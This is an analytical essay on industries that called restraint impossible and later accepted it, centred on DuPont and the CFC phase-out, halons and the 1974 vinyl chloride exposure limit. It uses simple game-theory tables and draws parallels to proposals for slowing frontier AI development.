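# How often industries have called restraint impossible and then agreed to it

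## What it means to call restraint impossible, and to be wrong

In March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refused three US senators' request that the company stop making them. CFCs cooled refrigerators and puffed up plastic foam, and the chlorine in them was destroying the ozone layer. Three weeks after the refusal, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

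Firms, trade bodies and whole scientific professions have often responded to calls for limits on something dangerous by saying that the limits cannot work. Some later agreed to them, and some turned out to be right. How often has each happened, and could anyone have told the cases apart beforehand? These questions now matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models and the few companies that build them. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment, notes that leaders of that industry have recently proposed slowing down.

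Restraint means stopping, limiting or slowing an activity that those engaged in it could profitably continue, so dropping a product that has stopped selling does not count. A claim of impossibility is a public statement, by the people who would have to hold back, that a given restraint cannot be achieved. Forecasts by outsiders are excluded because outsiders have no position of their own to reverse.

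### Four claims under one word

"Impossible" in these disputes seldom means what it would mean in physics. It can cover four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

One claim is that people need the product and no substitute exists. This describes technology at a certain date, so it can be true even when restraint is possible. A phase-out, which is a scheduled reduction to zero, leaves time to find substitutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that when DuPont announced the end of CFCs, its own officials said alternatives for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away.

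*The cost would be ruinous.* Firms making this claim accept that they could stop, but say that they or the wider economy could not bear the cost. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, DuPont testified that moving the end of CFCs forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". In October 1991, after new findings that ozone was thinning faster than expected, the company set 1996 as its own date, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). This shows that DuPont could accept the date, but it does not show how much disruption followed.

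A restraint can also be very costly without being impossible. In a 1981 ruling on a limit for cotton dust in workplaces, the U.S. Supreme Court read "feasible" in the safety statute as "capable of being done" and held that the regulator did not have to weigh costs against benefits. The political theorist Zofia Stemplowska (2016), in *Feasibility*, similarly separates the difficult from the costly. Carrying a friend by bicycle from Oxford to Heathrow is difficult, while kissing a frog is easy but disgusting. She argues that only difficulty affects whether something is feasible. A claim about cost is therefore a claim of impossibility only if the cost would stop firms from complying at all, for instance by closing them.

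Some firms call restraint impossible because *rivals would carry on*. The firm could stop, and could afford to if everyone else stopped too, but if it stopped alone its customers would go elsewhere and the harm would continue. This happened after the United States restricted CFCs in aerosol cans in the 1970s and European governments declined to follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) puts the loss to American makers at about 20% of the world market. *The Closing Window* (2026) applies the same reasoning to governments: a state that slows its own AI development risks falling behind the others.

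*Compliance could not be checked.* Everyone might sign an agreement and some could then cheat unseen. How serious this problem is depends on the activity. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody can resign in protest invisibly, that people can show or hide a vaccination scar, and that it may be impossible to prove whether someone has fouled a public pond. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) treats AI as similar to the pond, since developers can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and could train new models in secret.

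A single speech may make all four claims, and the claims overlap. Maxwell and Briscoe report that by the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements for CFCs but judged them all too toxic or too expensive. So "no substitute" partly meant that there was none at the going price.

### Alone and together

"We cannot do it alone" and "it cannot be done" sound alike, and speakers confuse them. A hockey player in an example of Schelling's kept them distinct. In 1969, after a Boston player suffered a severe head injury, he told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish and that he did so because the others did. He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them." He was refusing to act alone and asking for a common rule, a limit that binds all competitors at once.

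In *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, Lawford-Smith (2012) imagines four furniture removers who drop a piano on a child. Each can truthfully say "I cannot lift this", but it would be absurd to conclude that the piano must stay where it is, because the four can lift it together.

Lawford-Smith acknowledges a difficulty, however. A remover has a duty to take his corner only if he believes the others will take theirs, and none of the four can get the group to act by himself. Stemplowska extends the point. If everyone on Earth who could touch their own nose tried to do so next Tuesday, nearly all would succeed. It would still be odd to call the worldwide nose-touching feasible, because the ease of each person's part does nothing to get billions of people to do it. So for something to be "possible together", there must be a means of bringing people together, such as a league with a rulebook,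 a legislature or a treaty. An industry that says it cannot stop alone may be telling the truth, in which case what matters is whether such a means exists or could be built.

### Two firms and a penalty

Suppose two firms sell the same dangerous product. If both hold back, each earns 10. If both continue, each earns 7, perhaps because each spends heavily to outdo the other. A firm that continues alone takes its rival's customers and earns 12, and the one that held back is left with 3. One firm's earnings look like this:

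| | Rival holds back | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 10 | 3 |
| Firm continues | 12 | 7 |

If the rival holds back, the firm earns 12 by continuing and 10 by holding back. If the rival continues, the firm earns 7 by continuing and 3 by holding back. The firm therefore does better by continuing whatever the rival does, and the rival is in the same position. Both continue and earn 7 when they could have had 10, though neither has misunderstood anything. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player needs to know only its own payoffs for the argument to work. *The Tragedy of Productivity* models AI development this way. If its assumptions hold, the only stable outcome is that everyone accelerates, although all would be better off with joint restraint.

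Now add a penalty of 5 for continuing, on both firms.

| | Rival holds back | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm holds back | 10 | 3 |
| Firm continues, pays 5 | 7 | 2 |

With the penalty in place, holding back earns a firm 10 rather than 7 if its rival holds back, and 3 rather than 2 if its rival continues. So both firms hold back, neither ever pays the penalty, and each earns 10 instead of the 7 it earned before. Each has a selfish reason to ask for a penalty on itself, provided the other firm faces it too. A company can therefore say in good faith that it cannot stop and, the next year, that it would like the government to make it stop.

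Without a penalty, a firm earns 2 more by continuing than by holding back if its rival holds back, and 4 more if its rival continues, so only a penalty above 4 makes holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. With a penalty of 3, a firm would earn 10 by holding back and 9 by continuing if its rival holds back, but 3 by holding back and 4 by continuing if its rival continues. Each firm then does best to copy the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A penalty below 2 doesn't change either firm's best choice.

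Detection matters for the same reason. If inspectors catch a cheat only half the time, a penalty of 5 is worth 2.5 on average, which puts the firms back in the range where each copies the other. The inspectors would have to catch more than four cheats in five. A claim that compliance cannot be checked is thus an attack on the remedy for the rivals problem. And a penalty on only one of the two firms leaves that firm earning 3 and its competitor 12, which is roughly the complaint American CFC makers had about the aerosol rules. (With more than two firms, the number already holding back can also change the incentive to join.)

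The example assumes that shared restraint leaves the firms better off than shared competition, 10 against 7. Often it won't. Where the harm falls on outsiders and restraint would only reduce the firms' sales, they have no reason to ask for a common rule, and a government that wants one has to impose it.

Cigarette advertising in the United States came close to the textbook version. Time's *Tobacco* reported that in 1969 the nine American manufacturers offered, through the chairman of Philip Morris, to take all their commercials off television and radio together, and asked for protection against antitrust suits for doing so. They had been spending enormous sums competing with one another on the air. Leaving the air might also free them of the anti-smoking spots the networks had to carry. Congress wrote the ban into law in 1970. The political scientist Gideon Doron argues that the ban entirely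 suited the industry's interests, and points out that cigarette consumption had been falling before 1971 and then began to rise.

### Four questions for each case

Whether an industry reversed a claim of impossibility depends on what was said, when, and by whom. When DuPont refused to make dramatic cuts in March 1988, its chairman argued in a letter that the scientific evidence did not point to a need for them. The letter, quoted in *Du Pont*, a case study by the campaign group Greenpeace, called restraint unnecessary rather than impossible. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company's claim that restrictions would be impractical, because of their cost to the American economy, goes back to 1975. Treating the 1988 letter as a claim of impossibility would make a better story but would misrepresent what the chairman said. A reversal also requires later acceptance by the same firm, trade body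 or profession, so one member breaking ranks does not reverse the position of the whole trade.

A count of reversals has to check whether the restraint an industry accepted is the same one it had called impossible. DuPont's announcement of March 1988 carried no timetable, whereas the makers of foam food containers who followed it in April promised to convert by the end of the year, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted. The AI case raises the same difficulty. An open letter of March 2023 asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and no pause came. *Against Coercion* observes that industry leaders have since proposed slowing down when safety testing falls behind, without a complete freeze. That proposal is similar in spirit to a pause but much weaker, so treating the two as the same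 restraint would inflate the number of reversals.

An industry accepts restraint when it agrees to a limit or asks for one, and complies when it obeys a limit that somebody else imposed. Compliance is good evidence that the restraint was possible, but no evidence that the firm changed its mind. The two can be hard to separate in practice, because firms often volunteer shortly before the law would force them to act. The cigarette makers, for example, made their offer after the Federal Communications Commission had threatened to order their commercials off the air. That still counts as acceptance, but the threat should be recorded too, because the offer might never have come without it.

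After an industry agrees to restraint, we still need to check whether the restraint held and what it cost. Promises are easy to make. After the injury of 1969, another Boston player, Don Awrey, declared that he would start wearing a helmet no matter what anybody said. Schelling notes that anyone watching Boston's games on television could see he did not wear one. Cost also needs checking afterward, because the industry fighting a rule and the campaigners pressing for it both have an interest in what they forecast.

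### When a claim counts as wrong

A claim that a restraint was impossible was wrong if that restraint, or one close to it, later took effect and lasted under the conditions the claim covered, without the result that was supposed to make it impossible. The conditions matter because a treaty under which everybody stops does not disprove "we cannot stop alone", and a phase-out that takes ten years does not disprove "we cannot stop within two years". The result matters because a rule's opponents can still be proved right after it comes into force, if the factories do close or the cheating does go undetected.

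Whether a firm later accepts a limit does not settle whether it was wrong to call the limit impossible. A firm that fought a limit, lost, and then met it at modest cost was wrong, even if it never changed its position. A firm can also ask for a limit it once called unworkable before anyone has shown that the limit works, which leaves its original claim untested.

Calling a claim of impossibility right also takes evidence, because an industry that never held back may have been unable to or merely unwilling. Under Stemplowska's test, an action was feasible if any incentive would have moved the agent to take it. That test is sensible for philosophy but too broad for judging industries, because she allows any conceivable incentive, even immortality, and almost every claim of impossibility would then be wrong. It is safer to call a claim wrong only if the restraint actually happened, and right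 only if a real attempt failed for the stated reason. The remaining cases are undecided.

Selective memory also distorts the count. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that people remember failures of arms control more readily than weapons that were never built. When they do come across a case of restraint, they tend to explain it away by deciding that the technology was never viable.

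Hockey helmets show how later facts can change the verdict on a claim that restraint is impossible. *Newsweek* had written that players would not adopt helmets by individual choice. The National Hockey League made them compulsory in 1979, but only for newcomers; anyone already under a professional contract could sign a waiver and play without one. Yet most players had put on helmets before the league required it, and only about 30% still went without in the season before the rule, according to The Hockey News' *Helmet Holdouts*.

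## No substitute exists: the phase-out of CFCs

As with hockey helmets, some users of CFCs stopped using them before any rule required it, but the makers and many other customers said for years that nothing could replace the chemicals.

CFCs do not burn, have very low toxicity and were cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators and cars, propel hairspray, blow foam and clean circuit boards. They are also so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then loses that atom to another loose oxygen atom and can react with ozone again, so one chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Less ozone lets more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts reach the ground.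 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in 1974.

### A promise with a condition

DuPont owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Maxwell and Briscoe recount that in 1975 DuPont officials pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". They asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for that research, and DuPont and other chemical companies put $3–5 million into it. A company spokesman also warned that CFC-related industries contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

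Those two figures measure the size of the industries, not what a limit would cost, because a factory that changes its refrigerant still makes refrigerators. The pledge also implied that DuPont could stop if it had to.

Spray cans were the first test of the claim. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would give up CFC propellants. Other consumer companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), almost every American company had switched by the time federal agencies banned the propellants in 1978. (Stephen Andersen worked on the phase-out as a manager at the US Environmental Protection Agency, so he is well informed but not neutral.) A DuPont spokesman complained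 that the schedule "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products".

The claim that no substitute existed was true for DuPont, which had hoped to sell spray-can makers a less harmful chemical but ran out of time. The spray-can makers themselves had plenty of replacements, including hydrocarbon gases, pumps, roll-ons and creams. Hydrocarbons were so much cheaper than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry later led its own switch. A seller who says there is no substitute may mean that he has no other product to offer. Some buyers had less excuse for making the claim. Andersen and colleagues note that European aerosol companies went on denying that alternatives existed while the European sprays on sale in the United States contained no CFCs.

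The loss of the spray-can market left American producers with too many plants. Adjusted for inflation, CFC prices stayed flat for more than a decade, and DuPont had to give its large customers heavy discounts.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the limits to other uses and eventually ban CFCs, after the National Academy of Sciences had forecast a 16% loss of ozone. DuPont helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a trade association of CFC makers and users, to resist the plan. The Alliance needed little effort, because the Academy cut its forecast to 2–4% in 1982 and 1983 reports, the Reagan administration had little sympathy for wider rules, and the public had lost interest once spray cans stopped using CFCs.

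DuPont then stopped funding its research on substitutes. It had spent some $70 million on it in the second half of the 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* by the political scientist Robert Falkner. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, explained the decision by writing that "the substitutes could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". Customers would not pay more while CFCs stayed on sale, so no company had reason to build the plants that would have made substitutes available.

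### The statement of September 1986

In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. CFC output was also growing again, as demand from car air conditioning, refrigeration and foam replaced the lost demand from spray cans. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, put that growth into atmospheric models and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario they tried. DuPont's assessment was that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior managers agreed. The company let the Alliance announce a change of policy first, then published its own new policy in September.

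Joseph Glas, who directed the division that made Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, set out the company's position in a statement of about two pages, much of it about what scientists did not know. He wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that measurements showed no persistent change in total ozone over twenty years, but that all the models now predicted significant losses if emissions rose to between three and five times their current level. He added that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth and that finding one might take decades, so it would be prudent to limit the world's emissions in the meantime. Glas was treating uncertainty as a reason to act, although DuPont had treated it as a reason to wait in 1975.

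According to Glas, DuPont had published findings in 1980 that several compounds met its environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some uses of CFCs, though not all. One of them, which the industry later renamed HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production and could have cooled far more refrigerators if someone had designed equipment for it. But neither the market nor regulators had given anyone an incentive to do that. With the right incentives, Glas wrote, alternatives could be on sale in volume in "roughly five years", the time companies would need for toxicity tests, new plants and redesigned equipment.

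Price, then, was the main obstacle. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the industry expected the new chemicals to sell for 5 to 10 times as much as the main CFCs. A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated that the substitutes would cost 3 to 5 times the price of CFCs to produce, when CFCs sold for between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram. But a refrigerator contains very little refrigerant. If it holds a quarter of a kilogram, the CFC costs about 40 cents at $1.50 a kilogram, and a substitute at ten times the price costs less than $4. (The insulating foam would add to this.) A buyer would scarcely notice the difference, but no manufacturer would have redesigned its compressors and paid the extra while its competitors could still buy CFCs.

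Glas's estimate was good. The leading replacement for CFCs in car air conditioning, a chlorine-free compound called HFC-134a, reached the market in 1991, according to the *Synthesis of the Reports of the Ozone Scientific Assessment Panel* (1991), which the United Nations Environment Programme prepared for the governments limiting CFCs.

In the same statement, Glas pointed to trade and economic fairness and concluded that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". After its losses under the aerosol ban, DuPont asked for a common rule for itself and its rivals, in the form of a protocol to the Vienna Convention. Under that 1985 treaty, governments had promised to cooperate on ozone research but had set no limits. In 1986 DuPont accepted a ceiling on emissions but had not yet agreed to cut or end them.

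### From half to nothing

In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their production and imports of CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993). The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join. The EPA and environmental groups had wanted a complete phase-out within ten years. DuPont preferred a 20- to 30-year transition, and it supported the Protocol partly because the alternative was a stricter American law.

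At that point, neither the producers nor their customers accepted that a complete phase-out was feasible. Falkner describes a widespread belief that "essential uses" would prevent one. Electronics companies insisted that they could not clean circuit boards without the solvent CFC-113, and the US military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required its suppliers to use it.

DuPont abandoned this view in March 1988. Its chairman had refused the three senators' request early that month. On 15 March an international group of scientists, the Ozone Trends Panel, reported that the northern hemisphere had already lost 1.7–3% of its ozone, and up to 6% in winter, although models had predicted losses only in the long term. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, and they judged that the stratosphere would recover only if CFCs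 were almost eliminated. Senior managers accepted the advice in less than a week.

DuPont still had no finished CFC substitute for refrigeration. HFC-134a had yet to pass its safety tests, and Steed told the Los Angeles Times that there were no guarantees. During a recent two-year toxicity test of a promising replacement for the electronics solvent, the company's biologists had warned managers not to count on the compound. DuPont committed itself to ending CFC production only as substitutes became available, without knowing whether its main replacement would pass. Even this conditional commitment alarmed customers who had been DuPont's political allies for years and who owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs for servicing.

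According to Falkner, DuPont spent over $30 million on alternatives in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990.

Attention then turned to the deadline. DuPont had already set a goal of phasing out CFCs by 2000, and governments adopted the same deadline in June 1990. DuPont's warning to Congress in January 1990 was therefore aimed only at a faster schedule, which would have ended in July 1996. At the same hearing, a trade body called the Air-Conditioning and Refrigeration Institute went further. It was "certain" that the country's cooling equipment could not survive, according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry forecasts of this kind. The institute predicted shutdowns in supermarkets, office buildings, hotels and hospitals.

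In 1991 DuPont executives, citing new measurements from the Arctic, urged the head of the EPA to speed up the timetable, and that October the company adopted 1996 as its own deadline. In November 1992 the parties to the Protocol, meeting in Copenhagen, agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 1 January 1996, six months earlier than the date DuPont had warned against. DuPont's change of position is the clearest reversal in the CFC story, because in under two years the company accepted almost exactly the restraint it had opposed.

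### What the change cost

The mass shutdowns that the refrigeration institute had called certain did not happen. The Protocol limits making and importing CFCs but allows people to recover and reuse what already exists, so owners could keep old machines running. Garage mechanics began capturing leftover refrigerant instead of letting it escape into the air. Andersen and colleagues put sales of recovery and recycling equipment at more than $2 billion within a year of the equipment's approval. This spending was a cost of the phase-out, though the buyers also got refrigerant they could reuse.

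Car air conditioning came closest to the predicted trouble. About 140 million American cars needed CFCs for servicing, and DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, just as carmakers were bringing in the new systems. Carmakers lobbied for an exemption. The government feared that higher repair bills would anger voters, so it asked DuPont to keep making CFCs for another year, which embarrassed both of them. By mid-1993 some developed countries had local shortages and sharp price rises, according to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993). In other countries prices had fallen, and the factories making the new chemicals were running below capacity.

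The total cost is harder to establish. In 1989, UNEP's experts expected the first half of the reduction to carry little or no net cost. Two years later they thought that many large uses could end at a saving. Cooling was the exception, because moving its deadline from 2000 to 1997 might cost several billion dollars. Owners would have to scrap or convert working equipment, and an even earlier date would cost disproportionately more. *The High Cost Of Cool*, a critical study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market group, forecast costs of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning in the United States alone. These figures are all forecasts, and the economist James Hammitt observed in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?* (2000) that researchers had done little to check such forecasts against the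 results.

The evidence on prices is firmer. By 1993 Japanese producers had cut the price of HFC-134a to about $3.30–6.00 a kilogram, or 3 to 5 times the 1986 price of CFCs. This was at or below the bottom of the range the industry had expected. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the high price of substitutes never became a major obstacle, because CFCs made up so little of the cost of most finished products.

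Consumption also fell much faster than the treaty required. Britain halved its use between 1986 and 1989, almost ten years before it had to, according to a report summarised in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. By late 1991 the world was using 40% less than in 1986.

The electronics companies, which had been sure that they needed CFC-113, were among the quickest to stop using it. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards. Other manufacturers changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 tonnes in 1992, while the chemical companies were still looking for a replacement to sell. Falkner attributes the speed to the electronics industry's frequent changes of method and its weak ties with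 the chemical suppliers.

Refrigerator makers had close ties with their chemical suppliers and waited for them to provide a substitute. Their sector's use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Manufacturers called CFCs essential, though they had rejected a cheap alternative, hydrocarbons such as propane and butane. In 1992 the campaign group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German factory to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. Germany's main manufacturers campaigned against the design and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon refrigerators had 90% of the German household market. American companies stayed with HFC-134a. Hydrocarbons are flammable, and US safety rules in effect kept refrigerators that used them off the market.

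By 2017, only about 15% of the applications that had once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to related fluorine compounds, Andersen and colleagues estimate. In the rest, people had changed the process, contained the chemical better or done without the product. An industry that looks for something else to sell for the same job will tend to miss these options. Among the fluorine compounds, HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well.

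### Halons

Halons, which are related to CFCs but contain bromine, were used to protect computer rooms, aircraft, tanks and oil platforms from fire. The main halons destroy roughly 2 to 13 times as much ozone as the same weight of the most common CFCs. In 1986 people widely believed that every use of halons was essential, according to the National Research Council's *Fire Suppression Substitutes and Alternatives to Halon for U.S. Navy Applications* (1997). The negotiators at Montreal agreed only to freeze halon production at its 1986 level, starting in 1992.

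That belief was based on a mistaken idea of where the halon went. The EPA and fire-protection specialists found that firefighting accounted for less than 10% of emissions. Nearly all the rest came from tests, training and accidental discharges. At the time, the main American fire-safety association was planning to require a full discharge test for every new system of one common type. Computer manufacturers then confirmed that water sprinklers could protect most of their equipment, contrary to halon advertisements, and insurers agreed to offer their best rates to buildings without halon.

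The specialists who contributed to UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) agreed that no chemical matched halons, but most of them thought that conservation and other kinds of fire protection would allow a complete phase-out by 2005. Some believed that a 60% cut within five years was the most anyone could achieve, and that a phase-out could follow only if new chemicals appeared. Others considered any timetable premature. As a group, then, the experts did not declare a phase-out impossible, although a minority came close.

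By late 1991 a study for the British government had found that halons could already be replaced in most uses, particularly portable extinguishers, according to a minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1991). At Copenhagen the following year, governments agreed to end halon production in developed countries on 1 January 1994, two years before CFC production. They allowed for exemptions, but applicants asked for less than 200 tonnes of halon 1301, the type used in fixed systems, and no aircraft manufacturer applied. UNEP's halon committee calculated that retired equipment would yield about 5,400 tonnes of halon 1301 in 1994 alone, and it unanimously recommended granting no exemptions.

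Halon production stopped on schedule with little disruption, but some uses still required halons. In 1997 the National Research Council put these uses at 15–20% of those of 1986, and a later Montreal Protocol report, cited in *The importance of continuing to carefully manage the world's existing halon resources*, estimated that commercial aviation would need halons for another 40 to 50 years. People who called halons irreplaceable in aircraft were right for a long time, but they were wrong to think this made new production necessary, because the existing stock could supply the remaining uses.

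### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont attributed its 1988 decision to the science. Heckert said that the company had acted without hesitation once hard evidence appeared, and another DuPont official, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. DuPont later told a House committee that it had been "responding to the rapid advances in the science". The dates partly support this explanation. The company had promised in 1975 to follow credible research, and in 1988 it acted within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report.

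But the science alone does not explain the decision. Falkner points out that the panel had not conclusively proved that CFCs caused the losses it measured and had not prescribed any policy. DuPont could have defended the Montreal limits as a reasonable compromise, as most of its customers did after reading the same findings. The change of 1986 is even harder to attribute to the science, because Glas wrote at the time that there was no immediate hazard and that total ozone had shown no persistent change.

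In 1986 DuPont faced the prospect of an American law. EPA officials were saying in public that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Steed and Kevin Fay, the Alliance's director, believed that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. Such a law, like the aerosol ban, would have bound American producers but not European ones, whereas a treaty would at least bind both. DuPont's research spending also followed the threat of regulation. The company paid for work on substitutes while regulation threatened in the 1970s, stopped when the threat faded and began again in 1986. Scientific concern rose and fell at about the same times, so the two causes can't be completely separated using the budget. But Heckert said the work stopped because of what customers would pay, and that depended on whether the cheaper product stayed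 legal.

Profit was also a motive, though it explains little on its own. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, at below-average margins. Substitutes were likely to sell at high prices with few competitors, because making them required difficult chemistry and plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars. DuPont had also done more research than most of its rivals. Yet it had known since 1980 that the alternatives would cost more, and it spent that year organising against limits. Expensive substitutes were worth making only once governments were going to restrict the cheap product. From then on, DuPont had good reason to want the restriction to cover everyone, on a schedule it could meet.

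A more suspicious explanation is that DuPont wanted a ban because its patents on CFCs were running out. Company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had played no part. Their denial is weak evidence because the company was an interested party, but the dates support it. General Motors had patented the CFC family by about 1930, and American patents then lasted 17 years, so the basic patents had expired decades before the phase-out.

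In 1986, European producers suspected instead that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a treaty to exploit it. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that allowed some growth. The evidence for a breakthrough is thin, since DuPont's main candidate for refrigeration still faced years of toxicity tests in 1988. Events also did not go entirely as the company had planned. It lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business when electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning altogether. Congress taxed the windfall from rising CFC prices, and in 1990 it set an eventual end date for HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. DuPont had told Congress that year that HCFCs were absolutely necessary because other substitutes would not be available in large enough volumes. By 1991 it had accepted limits on the most damaging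 HCFCs.

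## The cost would close the industry: vinyl chloride and car exhaust

DuPont agreed to give up CFCs before any law required it. American plastics makers and carmakers had less choice in the 1970s, because the government set limits on vinyl chloride and car exhaust, with deadlines for meeting them. Both industries warned that complying could shut them down and went to court, but they then kept making and selling their products under the limits.

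### Thirteen deaths

Vinyl chloride is a gas that chemical plants turn into polyvinyl chloride (PVC), a plastic used in pipes, flooring and cable. In January 1974 B.F. Goodrich, the largest American producer of PVC, told government health officials that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that no more than 20 to 30 people get each year. Other companies then reported deaths among their workers. The count had reached 13 by the time the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the resulting exposure limit in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975).

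As early as 1961, Dow Chemical, whose scientists had found liver trouble in rats and rabbits, recommended that workers breathe no more than 50 parts of vinyl chloride per million parts of air (ppm). The industry kept its limit at 500 ppm. In 1970 university researchers commissioned by the manufacturers' trade association gave the same advice, and the industry again left its limit unchanged.

After the deaths, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, issued an emergency order in April 1974 that cut the limit from 500 ppm to 50. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry reported that 50 ppm had given mice the same cancer. In May, OSHA proposed that workers should breathe "no detectable level" of the gas. On 1 October, it set the limit at 1 ppm averaged over eight hours, with brief peaks of up to 5 ppm allowed.

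The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard* quotes an industry statement that called anything below 50 ppm "uneconomic and all but impossible to meet". The president of the Society of the Plastics Industry, the trade association, said the May proposal would force producers to "close down immediately". Firestone, a large PVC maker, said the final rule put the industry "on a collision course with economic disaster". *Regulation* (Mouzoon and Lincoln, 2011), written for Public Citizen, a campaign group that favours regulation, takes the last two statements from newspapers of the time.

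The industry also had a study by the consultants Arthur D. Little, which forecast the loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, described this in its review of 1975 as the forecast for a ban on vinyl chloride, but nobody adopted a ban. About 350,000 people worked in the plants that shaped PVC into products, and only about 6,500 in those that made the gas and the plastic. Most of the lost jobs therefore had to be in industries that bought PVC, such as the car industry, which the study predicted would shut down entirely.

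Mouzoon and Lincoln link the forecast to the "no detectable level" proposal, while Firestone said the final rule would "throw 2 million jobs down the drain". Either way, the number applies only if no plant could meet the limit, making it effectively a ban. But the two sides disagreed about whether plants could meet it, and counting the jobs that depend on PVC can't settle that.

The industry had better evidence from Foster D. Snell, a consulting firm that the Labor Department had hired. The firm concluded that engineering average levels below 2–5 ppm in plants making the gas, and below 10–15 ppm in plants making PVC, was uncertain or infeasible. It estimated that the price of the gas would rise from 7.41 to 7.69 cents a pound, or about 4%, if its makers went down to 2–5 ppm. If they had to reach an undetectable level, the price would rise to 12.71 cents, about 72% above the original.

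OSHA conceded much of this. It agreed that plants would not reach 1 ppm for every job in the near future, and predicted only that they would eventually do so "for most job classifications most of the time". Workers would wear respirators where engineering controls fell short.

The companies told the Second Circuit that the 1 ppm limit was technologically and economically infeasible. In January 1975 the judges replied that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". The court observed that companies had made similar predictions about a 50 ppm limit and had then made vast improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year, which was encouraging but still far above 1 ppm. The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* noted that the court had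 dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply, so the plants' later performance is much better evidence on that question than the ruling.

### How the plants complied

PVC makers produced the plastic in batches, using closed vessels that held 2,000 to 6,000 gallons. Plastic built up on the walls, and at many companies a worker climbed inside and chipped it off, breathing a high concentration of vinyl chloride gas. Machines, emulsions or high-pressure water could also remove the plastic, and some companies already used them. Gas also escaped at pipe joints and when workers filled tank cars, where better maintenance and ventilation helped.

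Goodrich was one of the companies that had told the court the limit was infeasible. In August 1975, ten months after the final rule, it announced a process that captured leftover gas before it could reach the workers. The process met the limit without respirators. By the following April, about fifteen months after losing in court, Goodrich had licensed the process to six other corporations, according to Mouzoon and Lincoln, and was earning money from competitors that needed to comply.

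The industry then expanded. PVC shipments in the first half of 1976 were nearly 52% higher than a year before, though this overstates the growth because early 1975 was the bottom of a recession. Plans for new plants are harder to attribute to the business cycle. Firestone, which had said the rule would force it out of plastics, announced a plant that would triple its capacity.

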